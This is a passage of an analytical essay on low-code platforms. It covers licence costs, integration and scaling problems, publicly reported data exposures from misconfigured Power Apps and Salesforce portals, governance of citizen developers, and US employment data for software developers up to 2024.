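For 50 users the platform is cheaper, even after adding the cost of some days of work to build the app. For 5,000 users the licences cost more than 30 times as much as the custom app, and the price rise alone adds $120,000 a year. The custom app might cost more than assumed here if it has to serve 5,000 people, but it would still be cheaper at ten times the assumed cost.

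These figures are for a company with only the laptop app, which is unfair to Microsoft because the licence covers any number of apps. With 33 similar apps, the custom versions would cost about as much as the licences. In their 2015 report for Forrester, Rymer and Richardson also thought per-user pricing worked well once everyone used many low-code apps, but they warned customers that they might never reach that level of use. In what they called the nightmare scenario, a company finds the platform too expensive for further projects and is left with one odd app that nobody wants to maintain.

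Licences for occasional users can also be much cheaper. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, describes a pay-as-you-go plan that costs $10 a month for each person who actually uses an app. Ten loans a day might involve 250 borrowers and managers a month, which would cost $30,000 a year, or $90,000 over three years, close to the cost of the custom app. A company that chose the wrong plan could pay 28 times as much for the same app.

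SAMexpert reports that in January 2026 Microsoft removed another plan, which charged per user for a single app, from its licensing guide without announcing the change. After its partners complained, Microsoft said that many existing customers could keep the plan but most new ones could not buy it. SAMexpert put the price increase for customers who had to switch at 100% to 300%.

### Bubble's new unit of work

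Bubble, a no-code platform popular with small companies building web products, charges by activity instead of by number of users. In April 2023 it announced that it would replace its measure of activity, server capacity, with one it called workload (Bubble, 2023). Capacity had limited how much work an app could do at once, so a busy app slowed down. Workload adds up everything an app does in a month, such as searching for data or contacting another system. Existing customers could keep their old plans until October 2024 for about 10% more.

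Bubble's founders explained the change in *More context on our changes to pricing* (2023). Each time they made the servers faster, apps needed less capacity, so the company earned less from selling it. Charging for workload removed that problem for Bubble, but customers had built their apps with no reason to limit it. One found that updating 500 records had used about 60,000 units. Another had used 22 million units in a month, 88 times the 250,000 included in the Growth plan, and expected to leave Bubble.

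Within days, Bubble announced in *An Update to Workload, Plus More Transparent Calculations* that it was cutting the charges for important activities by 50% to 99%, and predicted that apps' total workload would fall by 30% to 90%. Even a 90% reduction would have left the heaviest user above with 2.2 million units, nearly nine times the plan's allowance. A customer on Bubble's forum who built business reports still expected to pay four times as much as before, but called the platform a bargain at that price.

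Bubble advised customers to make their apps more efficient. Its staff could usually reduce an app's workload by 30% to 40% fairly quickly, and in some apps a single recurring workflow accounted for 95% of the workload. Customers could do this work in the visual editor, but it is much like what programmers do to speed up a slow program. Customers who put it off could set a spending limit, but according to Bubble's manual, an app that reaches its workload limit goes offline until the owner pays for more or the next billing period begins.

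### More apps and more builders

Success can also leave a company with more apps than it can keep track of. The largest collection Rymer and Richardson had seen was 15,000 apps on one platform, with 7,000 of them in active use. The other 8,000 might have included both abandoned experiments and quarterly reports, so someone had to check which were still needed.

Apps on a shared platform can also interfere with each other. Rymer and Richardson warned that any new app could slow down all the others, and advised teams to test for this before release. On Salesforce, when one automation starts another, both normally count towards the same limits. In an example from Salesforce's lesson, a piece of code takes nine seconds and then starts a flow that needs two more. Either could run alone within the ten-second limit, but together they exceed it and both fail, and the person who built the flow may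 not know about the code.

Some platforms provide diagrams of which apps depend on a shared component, so that a builder can check before changing it. OutSystems and Appian offered these by 2015. Rymer and Richardson described a company where eight development teams had delivered 40 applications on one platform, so coordination was possible. But these were development teams, and somebody still had to decide who could change the shared components.

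### Where connectors fail

A connector to a popular online service can save a developer days of work. Power Apps has hundreds of connectors, but many are available only with the more expensive licences. Directions on Microsoft (2024), which advises companies on Microsoft products, gives those for Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as examples. In 2019 Microsoft added its connectors for SQL databases, Azure and Dynamics to this group, but it let existing apps use them on the old terms until October 2024.

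A connector needs the other system to have an interface, a documented set of requests that other programs may send. Modern systems usually have one, but a payroll system from the 1980s may not. The company can then arrange for the old system to produce a file every night, or use robotic process automation to type into its screens, which tends to break when the screens change. Otherwise it needs a developer to build an interface. The laptop app's builder cannot solve this from within the platform, even if the connectors are easy to set up.

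Even when the connection works, the records may not match. Suppose the personnel system identifies staff by number but the laptop app uses email addresses. An employee changes her surname and gets a new address, so the connector adds a second row for her to the People table. Her loan remains linked to the first row, and the overdue reminder goes to an address she no longer uses. Matching on the staff number would have prevented this, but the builder would have needed to realise that addresses change.

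Vendors also limit how many requests their platforms accept from other systems. A company on Salesforce's Enterprise Edition gets 100,000 incoming requests a day plus 1,000 for each standard licence. With 50 licences, it gets 150,000, shared by all its connections. A connector that looks up 2,000 customers one at a time every 15 minutes makes 192,000 requests a day and exceeds the quota by itself. Someone who knows how the connector works can easily keep it well under the quota by having it look customers up in batches, or only when something has changed.

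The hardest failures occur when a task changes two systems and only one of the changes succeeds. Salesforce's *Apex Developer Guide* explains that if one change in a transaction fails, the platform undoes all the changes to its own database. It cannot undo changes in an outside system. Suppose the laptop app saves an approved loan and then tries to update the equipment list in the finance system, which is down. The app now records laptop 14 as on loan, while the finance system still lists it as in the cupboard.

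The app could send the update again, but if the first message arrived and only the reply was lost, the finance system will record the loan twice. A customer on Bubble's forum described this problem. Many outside services expect a reply within ten seconds, but Bubble replied only after finishing every step of a workflow. When that took too long, the services treated the message as failed and sent it again. The customer worked around this by starting a second workflow for the slow steps, which used more workload and so cost more.

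Professional developers' standard remedies for this are to give each message a unique number, so that the receiver can ignore repeats, or to put messages in a queue, where they wait until the other system is ready. Some platforms support queues, but in their larger forum study, Alamin and colleagues found that questions about message queues were among the hardest to get an accepted answer to.

About 3,200 of the Stack Overflow questions in that study, or 12%, were about integration with outside systems. This probably understates the problem, because the study classified message queues under platform adoption. The questions show that people building on low-code platforms still faced ordinary integration problems, often ones that needed technical knowledge, although forum questions can't show how frequently connectors fail.

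### Large systems that run on low-code platforms

Despite these difficulties, some low-code applications can scale, and companies have built large systems with them. Vendors told Rymer and Richardson that their average application had 200 to 2,000 simultaneous users, and most could name bigger ones. The firm PointBeyond had built an application on Nintex for 41,000 users worldwide. The largest customer of ClaySys, another vendor, ran applications for 21,000 call-centre agents. A financial company had 1,025 applications on Appian, and a large Portuguese insurer had built its whole claims management system with OutSystems.

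Whether the platforms can scale without technical staff is a separate question. The trade-off between speed and control applies here too. Customers need developers with database skills if they want to tune the database themselves, but if they leave scaling to the vendor, they can do little when an app becomes slow. Rymer and Richardson wrote their advice for professional development teams, many of which worked inside business departments, so an app from a business department could still be the work of professional developers.

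Forrester also interviewed 33 customers in 2014 and 2015. They confirmed that the platforms could support large collections of applications from several teams, but some complained that the applications were hard to release and manage. Others struggled with complex forms and with mobile apps that needed an exact layout, and some had to use other products or write code for these. Most customers had not examined scaling before choosing a platform. They wanted to deliver quickly and trusted that the platform would scale later.

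The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because they covered only 33 customers and probably missed companies that had given up on their platforms. The largest user numbers came from the vendors, who had an incentive to mention their best cases. Even so, neither the vendors' examples nor the interviews include a system of this size that business staff built and ran without developers.

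## Security and responsibility for apps built by business staff

Premise 4 also assumes that companies can keep their apps secure without programmers. Vendors argued that if every building block is secure, an app made from the blocks should be secure automatically, and IT staff need to test only the blocks and the platform. *The Impacts of Low/No-Code Development on Digital Transformation and Software Development* (2021) presents this argument and cites OutSystems as its source.

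The vendor of a low-code platform can prevent some kinds of security fault in the apps built on it. An attacker who types database commands into a laptop request form will probably fail, because the vendor wrote the code behind the form and has tested it for thousands of customers. But the builder decides who may read each table, and the vendor can't know which tables a company wants to keep private.

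Suppose the equipment desk wants a public web page where visiting contractors can see which laptops are free. The page has to check the Loans table, so the builder gives everyone permission to read it. The page displays only laptop model names, but the permission covers the whole table, so a visitor who requests the table directly can get every loan, with its borrower and dates, even though every component is working correctly.

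### 38 million records on Power Apps portals

A very similar mistake in 2021 affected dozens of organisations that had built public websites with Power Apps portals, a Microsoft product that displays data from a company's tables. *By Design* (2021), a report by the security firm UpGuard, explains that the data exposure depended on two settings.

A portal showed records from a table through a "list". Builders could also switch on an OData feed for the list so that other programs could read it. The tables had permissions that kept anonymous visitors out, but these did not apply to a list unless the builder ticked "Enable Table Permissions" on another tab. The box was unticked by default, so a builder who switched on the feed without ticking it published the list to the whole internet, a risk that Microsoft's manual warned about.

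Anyone could look for open lists by adding "_odata" to a portal's address, which showed the names of the lists with feeds. Adding a list's name then brought up either its records or a refusal. An UpGuard analyst came across the first case on 24 May 2021. The firm then gathered the addresses of other portals and found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred of them. Some of the data was meant to be public, such as the locations of vaccination sites, so the analysts had to go through it by hand. They notified 47 organisations, whose portals had exposed 38 million records in total.

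| Organisation | Some of the exposed records |
|---|---|
| J.B. Hunt, a haulage company | 905,228 contacts, of which 253,288 included what looked like a Social Security number |
| State of Indiana | Covid-19 cases and contact details, covering 749,618 people |
| Denton County, Texas | 632,171 vaccination appointments |
| American Airlines | 470,400 names and contact details in a list called "test", and 398,890 in another |
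| New York City schools | 412,220 contacts and 291,955 student accounts |
| Microsoft | 332,000 people on its global payroll, with employee numbers |
| Maryland Department of Health | 280,410 appointments, apparently for Covid-19 tests |

Fewer than 38 million people were affected, because many appeared in more than one list. Indiana's two main lists had about 1.09 million records for the 750,000 people affected there.

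UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June, hoping that Microsoft would check every portal and warn the owners. Five days later Microsoft closed the case, having "determined that this behavior is considered to be by design". UpGuard spent the next few weeks contacting the organisations itself. Microsoft later warned its government customers, released a tool that detects open lists, and switched table permissions on by default for new portals. Jercich reports in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records* that a Microsoft representative played down the scale of the problem, saying that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way and that the main design tool already had strong privacy settings.

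Microsoft had a point, and UpGuard agreed that this was not strictly a software vulnerability. But the default was a poor one, because builders on hundreds of portals left the same box unchecked. Several government bodies told UpGuard that security reviews of their apps had missed the problem, so even specialist review did not always catch it. The report doesn't identify who built the portals, and some of the builders may have been experienced developers, so the case is not evidence that business staff make this mistake more often.

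Indiana also had trouble finding out whether anyone else had copied its data. Microsoft ran the servers and held the access logs, so the state had to ask for them. The logs eventually showed that nobody else had accessed the data.

### After the default changed

The security company Zenity tested the fix and reported in *The Microsoft Power Apps Portal Data Leak Revisited* that the editor did not allow users to save a list that had a feed but no table permissions. Microsoft had also begun to enforce the permissions on older portals, regardless of their builders' settings. This is an advantage of a shared platform, since nobody could have repaired hundreds of separately written websites at once. Enforcing the permissions could also break any app that relied on an open feed, and customers had to find and fix those apps themselves.

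In Power Pages, the newer name for Power Apps portals, builders can still open a table to everyone by giving permission to a role called "Anonymous users". Microsoft warns in *Assign table permissions* that this makes the data "visible to anyone". In September 2024, three years after the default changed, researchers found that permission settings on an NHS supplier's site had exposed more than a million records of NHS employees, including home addresses (Jackson, 2024, *1.1 Million UK NHS Employee Records Exposed From Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration*).

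In August 2026 an extortion group called ExfilSquad published 27 million records from 13 organisations, including the City of Atlanta and Britain's Department for Education. Maundrill (2026), in *Researchers Confirm ExfilSquad’s Access to Sensitive Data*, reports that the security firm Fortra considered badly configured Power Pages sites the most likely source. Fortra reasoned that a flaw in Microsoft's software would have produced tens of thousands of victims, whereas the group claimed only 15. FINRA, which regulates American brokerages, attributes the breaches more firmly to bad configuration in its *Cybersecurity Alert* and adds that the available evidence does not point to a software vulnerability.

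### Salesforce sites in Vermont and Washington

Salesforce customers have made the same kind of mistake. In April 2023 KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site, reported that many organisations were leaking private records from websites built with Salesforce Community. Visitors can log in to these sites or browse as guests, and administrators had given guests access to internal records. One Vermont state site exposed the names, Social Security numbers and bank account numbers of people who had applied for pandemic unemployment assistance. The state had at least four more sites exposing data, and found another when it checked.

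Vermont's chief information security officer, Scott Carbee, said the state had put the sites up quickly during the pandemic, without its normal security review. He complained about "the permissive nature of the platform" but also admitted, "we didn't have any native Salesforce developers". Salesforce replied that the platform was not at fault and that the company had given customers tools and guidance for checking guest access. Both explanations are plausible, because the guidance existed but Vermont had nobody whose job was to know about it.

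According to KrebsOnSecurity, Washington, D.C. hired a specialist firm, which concluded that the city's systems were not vulnerable. The city's interim security chief accepted that his team had overlooked some settings only after he saw a document, just downloaded from a public health department site, that contained a health worker's Social Security number. A researcher who wrote a program to look for open Salesforce sites found hundreds of other organisations with the same problem. The leaks continued for years. The Hacker News' *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (2026) describes an attacker who used a single server to take records from guest portals on Salesforce and ServiceNow, another business platform, for over a year.

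AI-generated apps have also had wrong access settings, and a company that writes its own website can leave a table open too. On a low-code platform, however, someone who has never worked on a system that strangers try to break into can make this mistake in a few clicks.

### Shadow IT and apps without an owner

In these cases the organisations at least knew that the websites existed. With shadow IT, the IT department doesn't know what staff are using, so it cannot check permissions, make backups or warn anyone about an upgrade. People usually turn to shadow IT because the official route is slow. *Enlisting Citizen Developers to Deliver Digital Business Value* (Krogh and Chun, 2025) cites a 2019 survey in which 77% of IT respondents and 71% of business respondents agreed that their IT team had a huge backlog of unbuilt requests. However, 69% of business respondents thought it mostly good to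 act outside IT's control, while 70% of IT respondents thought it mostly bad.

An approved platform can also accumulate apps that nobody monitors. Heuer, Kurtz and Böhmann, in *Towards a Governance of Low-Code Development Platforms*, studied a multinational consumer goods company whose office software included Microsoft's Power Apps and its automation tool, Power Automate. Before the company set any rules for them, it had 944 apps and 24,018 automations in one shared space, and it did not monitor them or control who owned them. Every employee could use all 419 connectors, and 695 of the automations used connectors that could link internal data to outside services.

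Only 258 people, or 1.25% of employees, were using the platform, an average of 93 automations each. That is implausibly high for people with other jobs to do. Some were presumably abandoned experiments or built by people who had left, but without ownership records the company could not easily have told which automations still mattered.

The laptop app could easily lose its owner. Suppose its builder moves to another employer. The app keeps running, so nobody notices that it has no owner. If the nightly copy from the personnel database logs in with her account, it stops when the IT department closes that account, and new recruits cannot borrow laptops. The vendor's upgrade notices go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The equipment desk eventually asks the IT department for help, but the department did not know the app existed.

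Krogh and Chun write that when an app built by business staff breaks down, IT departments often find they must rewrite it and neglect other projects to do so. At the Fortune 500 insurance company they studied, whose name they disguise, the chief engineer called the accumulated results of shadow IT "the wasteland of apps".

### A forecast nobody seems to have checked

Gartner predicted many of these problems in 2011. It forecast that at least a third of companies without a policy for citizen developers would encounter substantial vulnerabilities by 2014. It also expected duplicate apps, poor maintenance, and business departments that left IT to take responsibility for their failed projects.

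There seems to be no published check of the forecast, and one would have been difficult to carry out. It would have required a sample of companies without a policy and a rule for what counted as "substantial". The consumer goods company had 695 risky automations, but Heuer and colleagues do not report that anyone misused them, so whether it had encountered a vulnerability depends on what "encounter" means. Gartner also gave no figure for companies with a policy, so even if a third of those without one had run into trouble, that would not have shown that a policy helped.

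### Rules, reviews and support teams

Most organisations that took the problem seriously tried to manage citizen developers instead of banning them. Gartner recommended this in 2011, advising IT departments to offer approved platforms with the "sharp edges" removed. In slides for Microsoft, Forrester (2020) likewise presented low-code as a way to move shadow IT developers from unmanaged tools to managed ones.

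Approving a platform isn't enough, as the consumer goods company found. Somebody also has to decide which connectors people may use and with what data, and Heuer and colleagues put this first in their proposed rules. Microsoft has gradually given administrators more of these decisions. Since a preview in June 2023, they have been able to block anonymous access on all or some of a company's Power Pages sites to "avoid accidental exposure", according to Microsoft's *Disable anonymous access in Power Pages*. From September 2026, builders also have to name every column they expose through a site's programming interface instead of exposing them all with an asterisk, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted.

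Organisations can also review apps before release. Akbar, Rafi and Khan (2026), in *Low-Code Paradox in DevOps*, recommend giving low-code apps the same security reviews and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, as any other software. For a personal to-do list, this would take far longer than building the app. A company can avoid the problem by sorting apps into tiers of risk, perhaps like this:

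| App | Who can see the data | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| One clerk's to-do list | The clerk | No review |
| Laptop loans | Staff | IT checks the permissions and connectors, and the department names a second owner |
| Public page of free laptops | Anyone | Full security review, including an attempt to read the tables without logging in |

Many companies also set up a central support team, often called a centre of excellence, to train builders, answer questions and keep a list of apps. Viljoen, Radić and colleagues (2024) drew on 30 interviews with citizen developers and platform experts in *Governing Citizen Development to Address Low-Code Platform Challenges*, and concluded that technical experts were crucial to maintaining quality and limiting shadow IT. Alguera Kleine, Lorenz and Clauß (2026) interviewed 36 people in two firms for *Making Citizen Development Work Across Low-Code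 Maturity Levels*, and described a new role, the "low-code champion", who works between the IT department and the business.

### Whether the support is worth its cost

Technical staff have to choose connectors, check permissions, watch for unusual activity, trace missing owners and rescue apps that fail. Akbar and colleagues, who interviewed 12 IT professionals in Finland, Spain and China, conclude that setting up rules for such apps takes "a great deal of effort". None of these studies seems to have measured the hours, so it is unclear how much of the saving from low-code this work offsets.

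A rough calculation shows why some people think that supporting apps built by business staff uses up all the labour those apps save. Two full-time support staff together work about 3,400 hours a year. In Almeida's experiment, a professional using OutSystems built a complete app in 11.9 hours, so in 3,400 hours that person could build about 285 similar apps. A company whose business staff build only 50 a year would therefore save labour by replacing the support team with a developer. The saving would be larger if the calculation included the time business staff spend building.

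But Almeida's developers started with a finished specification. If a professional needed another 40 hours per app to find out what the department wanted, the break-even point would fall from 285 apps a year to about 65. The insurance company made its savings in finding out what departments wanted. Krogh and Chun report that on one project, business analysts settled the page design before the engineers joined, which spared both sides several rounds of revision. The projects needed more discussion than usual but less checking before release.

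Defenders of citizen development can also reject the comparison with a hired developer. They can argue that the IT department, with its long backlog, would never have built the laptop app, and that staff would have used a spreadsheet that nobody checked. If so, a few hours of support per app is a modest amount of work, and some of it replaces emergency repairs that IT would have had to make anyway. This argument is persuasive for small apps that staff would otherwise have improvised, but much weaker for an app like Vermont's, which the state would have had to build somehow and which needed a specialist from the start.

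Neither view does much to strengthen the prediction that developers would become obsolete. If supporting apps built by business staff takes as much technical work as the apps save, companies still need the same amount of technical labour. If the apps would not otherwise have existed, business staff are not taking work from developers, and supporting the apps is extra work for technical staff.

Premise 4 holds for some apps, at least in the periods between problems. The insurance company's chief engineer, Charles Weindorf, thought citizen developers could build "inside the firewall department-level applications with a very well-defined workflow" with minimal help from IT. The laptop app fits that description until the equipment desk asks for the public page.

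## What happened to software developers' jobs up to 2024

Companies in the United States employed about twice as many software developers in 2024 as in 2010. Premise 5 of the obsolescence argument is that demand for software will not grow enough to absorb the labour that easier tools save. If that were true, and the platforms saved a lot of labour, companies would have needed fewer developers as low-code spread.

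The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012), in *Software Developers*, counted 913,100 software developer jobs in 2010 and projected a 30% rise, to 1,184,000, by 2020. The bureau's figure for 2024, in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, is 1,693,800, which is 85.5% higher than in 2010. This probably understates the growth, because the official definition of a developer became narrower between those years.

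### Testers and web designers

In 2018 the government revised the official list of occupations that BLS uses to sort jobs, and gave software testers, who look for faults in programs, an occupation of their own. BLS counted 201,700 tester jobs in 2024, and 1,895,500 jobs for developers and testers combined. The combined figure is probably the better one to compare with 2010, because the 2010 figure seems to have included most testers too.

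The evidence comes from the Census Bureau, which uses a version of the same list. Its staff used to class testers either as developers or under a leftover heading for other computer jobs, according to Beckhusen's *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems* (2020). When they recoded old survey answers, they found that about 10% of the developers were testers, compared with less than 2% of the people under the leftover heading. A conversion table for BLS's own survey of employers, in Job Center of Wisconsin's *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program Estimates*, likewise matches the old developer occupations to developers plus testers.

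The 2010 figure of 913,100 is therefore best compared with 1,895,500, a rise of 107.6%. If we take 10% off the 2010 figure to exclude testers, the number of developers rose from about 821,000 to 1,693,800, or 106%. Neither calculation is exact, because the 10% comes from surveys taken after 2010, but it is fair to say that the number roughly doubled.

The same revision could make growth in web developers' jobs look like a decline. BLS first published a separate figure for web developers for May 2012, when there were 102,940, according to Watson (2013), in *Implementing the 2010 Standard Occupational Classification in the Occupational Employment Statistics*. BLS's *Employment and wages for newly defined occupations, May 2021* (2022) gives 84,820. This 18% fall could be mistaken for an effect of no-code website builders, but the new list had moved designers of web pages and interfaces into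 a separate occupation, with 82,380 people. Together, the two occupations had 167,200 people, 62% more than the 2012 figure.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast was too low. In May 2021 the bureau counted 1,554,300 software developers and testers, 31% more than it had projected for 2020, even though the projection included the self-employed and the count did not.

Changes of job title within computing cannot explain the increase either. Data USA's *Computer & mathematical occupations*, which republishes government statistics, shows the whole group growing from 3.68 million people in 2014 to 6.05 million in 2024. (The site calls the 64.5% increase an annual average, but it is the ten-year total.) A few occupations were reclassified across the group's boundary in 2018, such as computer operators, who had previously counted as office staff, but they employed far too few people to account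 for an increase of 2.4 million.

The obsolescence argument is arguably about business software only, while these totals include people who write games and operating systems. BLS used to count applications developers separately, with 520,800 in 2010, but the 2018 list merged them with systems developers. The breakdown by industry is a partial substitute. Finance and insurance companies employed about 73,000 developers in 2010 (8% of the total) and 169,000 in 2024 (10%). Insurers supplied several of the low-code success stories in Forrester's 2015 report, so the platforms had a good chance to replace developers in this industry, but the number of developers there more than doubled.

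### Pay

The median pay of software developers and testers rose 45%, from $90,530 in 2010 to $131,450 in 2024. For developers alone, the 2024 median was $133,080. The median for all American workers rose 42%, from $34,750 in 2012 to $49,500 in 2024. Inflation accounts for most of both increases. In 2024 developers still earned more than two and a half times as much as the typical worker, but the ratio had not grown.

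Developers' pay kept up with pay in other occupations while their number doubled, so demand for developers must have grown about as fast as the supply. If universities and coding courses had trained more developers than companies wanted, competition for jobs should have made their pay fall behind.

### The decline of computer programmers

The number of computer programmers did fall. BLS counts them as a separate occupation from developers. They write and test code from specifications that developers or others draw up. For the laptop-loan app, a developer works out what should happen when a borrower has no manager, and a programmer turns that decision into code.

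| Month | Programmers | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 320,100 | $72,630 |
| May 2017 | 247,690 | $82,240 |
| May 2024 | 109,870 | $98,670 |

The figures all come from BLS's survey of employers, which excludes the self-employed. The first pair is from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, the second from a later BLS page, and the third from *Computer Programmers salary*, a website that republishes the survey. BLS's *Computer Programmers* gives a 2024 total of 121,200 programmers, including the self-employed.

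On these figures, the occupation closest to pure coding lost 66% of its jobs in 13 years. Its pay rose by 36%, less than the pay of workers in general. This is the best evidence in the employment data for the prediction that developers would become obsolete. It is also what we would expect if tools had removed what Brooks called the accidental work but not the essential work. But the decline has at least three possible causes, and low-code is only part of one of them.

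Some of the fall in programmer numbers is probably due to relabeling. The 2018 revision did not split up the occupation, and BLS used the same definition of a programmer in 2011 and 2017. But an employer can start calling the same person a developer, and BLS acknowledges that the two jobs' duties overlap in some businesses. Census Bureau figures, which are based on people's descriptions of their own work, suggest that the boundary is very blurred. Data USA's *Computer programmers* uses them to give 427,639 programmers in 2018 and 297,506 in 2024. The later figure is 2.7 times the one employers reported, presumably because many people call themselves programmers while their employers list them as developers.

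The Census figures also fell, by 30% in six years, so the way employers fill in forms does not fully explain the decline. The Census figures fell by about 6% a year, compared with 11% a year in the BLS survey between 2017 and 2024. Before 2017, the BLS figures fell by only 4% a year. The acceleration coincides with the rapid growth of low-code, but also with the new list of occupations, which BLS began using in its survey in November 2018, according to *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program*. Employers who had to reclassify their staff may have moved some of them out of the programmer category.

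Adding the two occupations together avoids this problem, because moving from one to the other does not change the total. Developers, testers and programmers together numbered about 1.23 million in 2010–11 and 2.01 million in 2024, a rise of 63%. This is smaller than the doubling among developers alone.

Companies also sent programming work abroad. EBSCO's *Computer Programmer*, a careers profile, attributes programmers' poor outlook to outsourcing and automation. Programmers were more exposed to offshoring than developers, because someone who works from a complete written specification can do so from almost anywhere. In 2012 BLS expected little offshoring of developers, since they should be close to their customers. In a count of American jobs, a programmer whose work moved to India looks the same as one replaced by a tool. These figures also can't show what happened to developers in the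 rest of the world, because they cover only American jobs.

The remaining explanation for the decline is automation, which BLS also cites. The careers publisher Vault adds that computer users are increasingly "able to write and implement their own programs", which is very close to the third premise of the obsolescence argument. But Vault gives no measurements, and its description covers scientists who learn Python as well as clerks who learn Power Apps.

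The decline therefore gives some support to a narrower prediction, that there would be less work for people who only turn other people's specifications into code. Even if low-code had caused the whole decline, which is very unlikely, it would have eliminated 210,000 jobs, while the number of jobs for developers and testers grew by about 980,000.

### How cheaper software can create work

A tool can reduce the labour in each app and still leave developers with more to do if customers respond strongly enough to lower prices. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut raises purchases by about 1.5%.

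For larger price cuts the effect compounds. If the elasticity *e* stays the same at every price, then multiplying the price by *p* multiplies purchases by *p*^(−*e*). Suppose a platform halves the labour in each app and the price halves with it. Customers then order 2^*e* times as many apps, each of which takes half the work:

| Elasticity | Apps ordered | Labour per app | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
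| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | Half | 0.71 of the old total |
| 1 | Twice as many | Half | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | Half | 1.41 times the old total |

A company with ten developers would need about seven in the first case, ten in the second and 14 in the third. In general, if the platform removes a share *s* of the labour and the price falls in proportion, total labour is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*), where *e* is the elasticity. The number of jobs therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, and the change is larger the more labour the platform saves.

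The elasticity is high when customers want many projects that they cannot justify at the current price. If the laptop-loan app would save a company $20,000 in staff time, the company will not order it for $32,000, the cost of the custom version described earlier. At $16,000 the app is worth ordering, and so is every other app that would save the company between $16,000 and $32,000. The elasticity is low when customers already have what they need. A company needs only one payroll system, so it will not order a second if the price halves.

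The backlogs that IT departments reported suggest that business apps are closer to the first kind. In its 2012 outlook, BLS similarly expected software delivered over the internet to lower costs, let businesses customise more and so increase demand for developers. But there seems to be no reliable estimate of the elasticity for business apps, and the simple calculation is too favourable to developers in one respect.

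This argument assumes that the price of an app falls as fast as the labour needed to build it. But the price also covers licences, hosting and the time that the department spends explaining what it wants. If developers' labour makes up half the price, halving that labour lowers the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers order 1.54 times as many apps, and the total work for developers falls to 0.77 of what it was. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep developers' total work unchanged. Business staff may also build some of the extra apps themselves, leaving professional developers only the support work on those apps.

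However, demand for programming can rise when tools improve. One example comes from shortly after the period when low-code grew fastest. *AI and Jobs* (2023) examined an online freelance marketplace after the release of ChatGPT, which can write code. It compared web developers with similar freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT presumably affected much less. Web developers' transaction volume rose by 6.4% relative to the comparison group. The study covers one marketplace over a short period, and the rise could include customers who moved there from elsewhere, but it suggests that a tool that speeds up coding doesn't necessarily take work from coders immediately.

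### Whether low-code had any effect on jobs

Premise 5 was wrong for the United States up to 2024, wherever the extra demand came from, because companies employed nearly twice as many developers despite the labour that low-code and other tools saved. The rise in employment does not show whether low-code itself created or destroyed developers' jobs.

Many other things increased demand for developers in those years. Smartphones gave almost every company a reason to commission an app. Cloud services let small firms launch software without buying servers, and low interest rates made it easier for start-ups to raise the money to hire. In 2012, two years before Forrester coined the term "low-code", BLS named mobile technology, health-care computing, security and computerised consumer products as reasons for its 30% projection. Low-code could therefore have eliminated many jobs without the total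 ever falling.

By a rough calculation, companies in the United States might have needed between 300,000 and 880,000 more developers in 2024 to produce the same software without low-code tools. SlashData's 2022 survey implied that these tools accounted for 9% to 26% of professional developers' work. If the tools made this work three times as fast, as in Almeida's experiment, doing it by hand would have required 18% to 52% more developers.

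These numbers are almost certainly too high as an estimate of lost jobs. They are based on the assumption that companies would have ordered every one of those apps even if each had taken three times the labour, meaning that the elasticity is zero. They also come from applying a worldwide survey to one country and counting visual game editors as business platforms. Still, an effect even a third that size would matter to the people affected, and nobody could detect it in the BLS totals.

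Comparing developer employment at companies that bought a platform and companies that did not could mislead, because a company's staffing plans may have affected whether it bought one. Fortune's *How Companies Are Developing More Apps With Fewer Developers* (2016) presented low-code as a response to the difficulty and expense of hiring developers. If companies bought platforms because they had more work than their developers could handle, the buyers would tend to be companies that were trying to hire anyway, and low-code would appear to increase employment even if it had no effect. If they bought platforms to cut costs, it would appear to reduce employment instead.

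No study seems to avoid this problem for low-code. Binzer and Winkler, in *Low-Coders, No-Coders, and Citizen Developers in Demand*, analysed 113,106 job advertisements from Indeed to find out what knowledge and skills employers wanted from people who work with the platforms. The advertisements are evidence that low-code created some specialised jobs, but they can't show how many conventional ones employers decided not to advertise. Rafi, Akbar and Mahmood, in *Low-Code and No-Code Tools*, ask whether the tools are an aid or a threat to professional developers, but they map the reported effects and don't estimate a change in employment.

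The claim that low-code took no jobs is also untested. In Built In's *Is No-Code Going to Steal Your Job?*, Teubner, an employee of the no-code vendor airSlate, argues that the small and medium-sized companies he works with would probably never have considered hiring developers for internal tools. If so, the apps those companies built did not replace any developers. His argument is plausible, at least for small apps. But Teubner has an interest in reassuring developers, and his argument does not cover large companies, which employ developers to build internal tools and might employ fewer because of low-code.

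A convincing test would need an instrument, meaning a reason for some companies to adopt a platform that is unconnected with their hiring plans. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses an instrument based on procurement to study GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. Companies that adopted Copilot hired fewer technical staff, mainly at junior level, but did not lose more of their existing staff. They also advertised fewer jobs, but the advertisements stayed open for the same length of time, which suggests that the companies wanted fewer people rather than having more trouble finding them.

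That result is about a different tool, but it is a reason not to read too much into the national totals. A coding tool can reduce hiring at the companies that use it while employment in the whole occupation is still far above its earlier level. Figures on new recruits are also needed, because a company that needs fewer developers can stop hiring juniors for a while without dismissing anybody, and total employment will barely change at first.

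Google's closure of App Maker in January 2021 might have allowed a similar test for low-code, because customers lost their platform for reasons unrelated to their own need for staff. If low-code had been replacing developers, those companies should then have hired more developers than similar companies whose platforms survived. But Google closed App Maker because so few people used it, so too few companies may have been affected for a difference to show.

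## How AI app generation differs from low-code, and how its apps have fared

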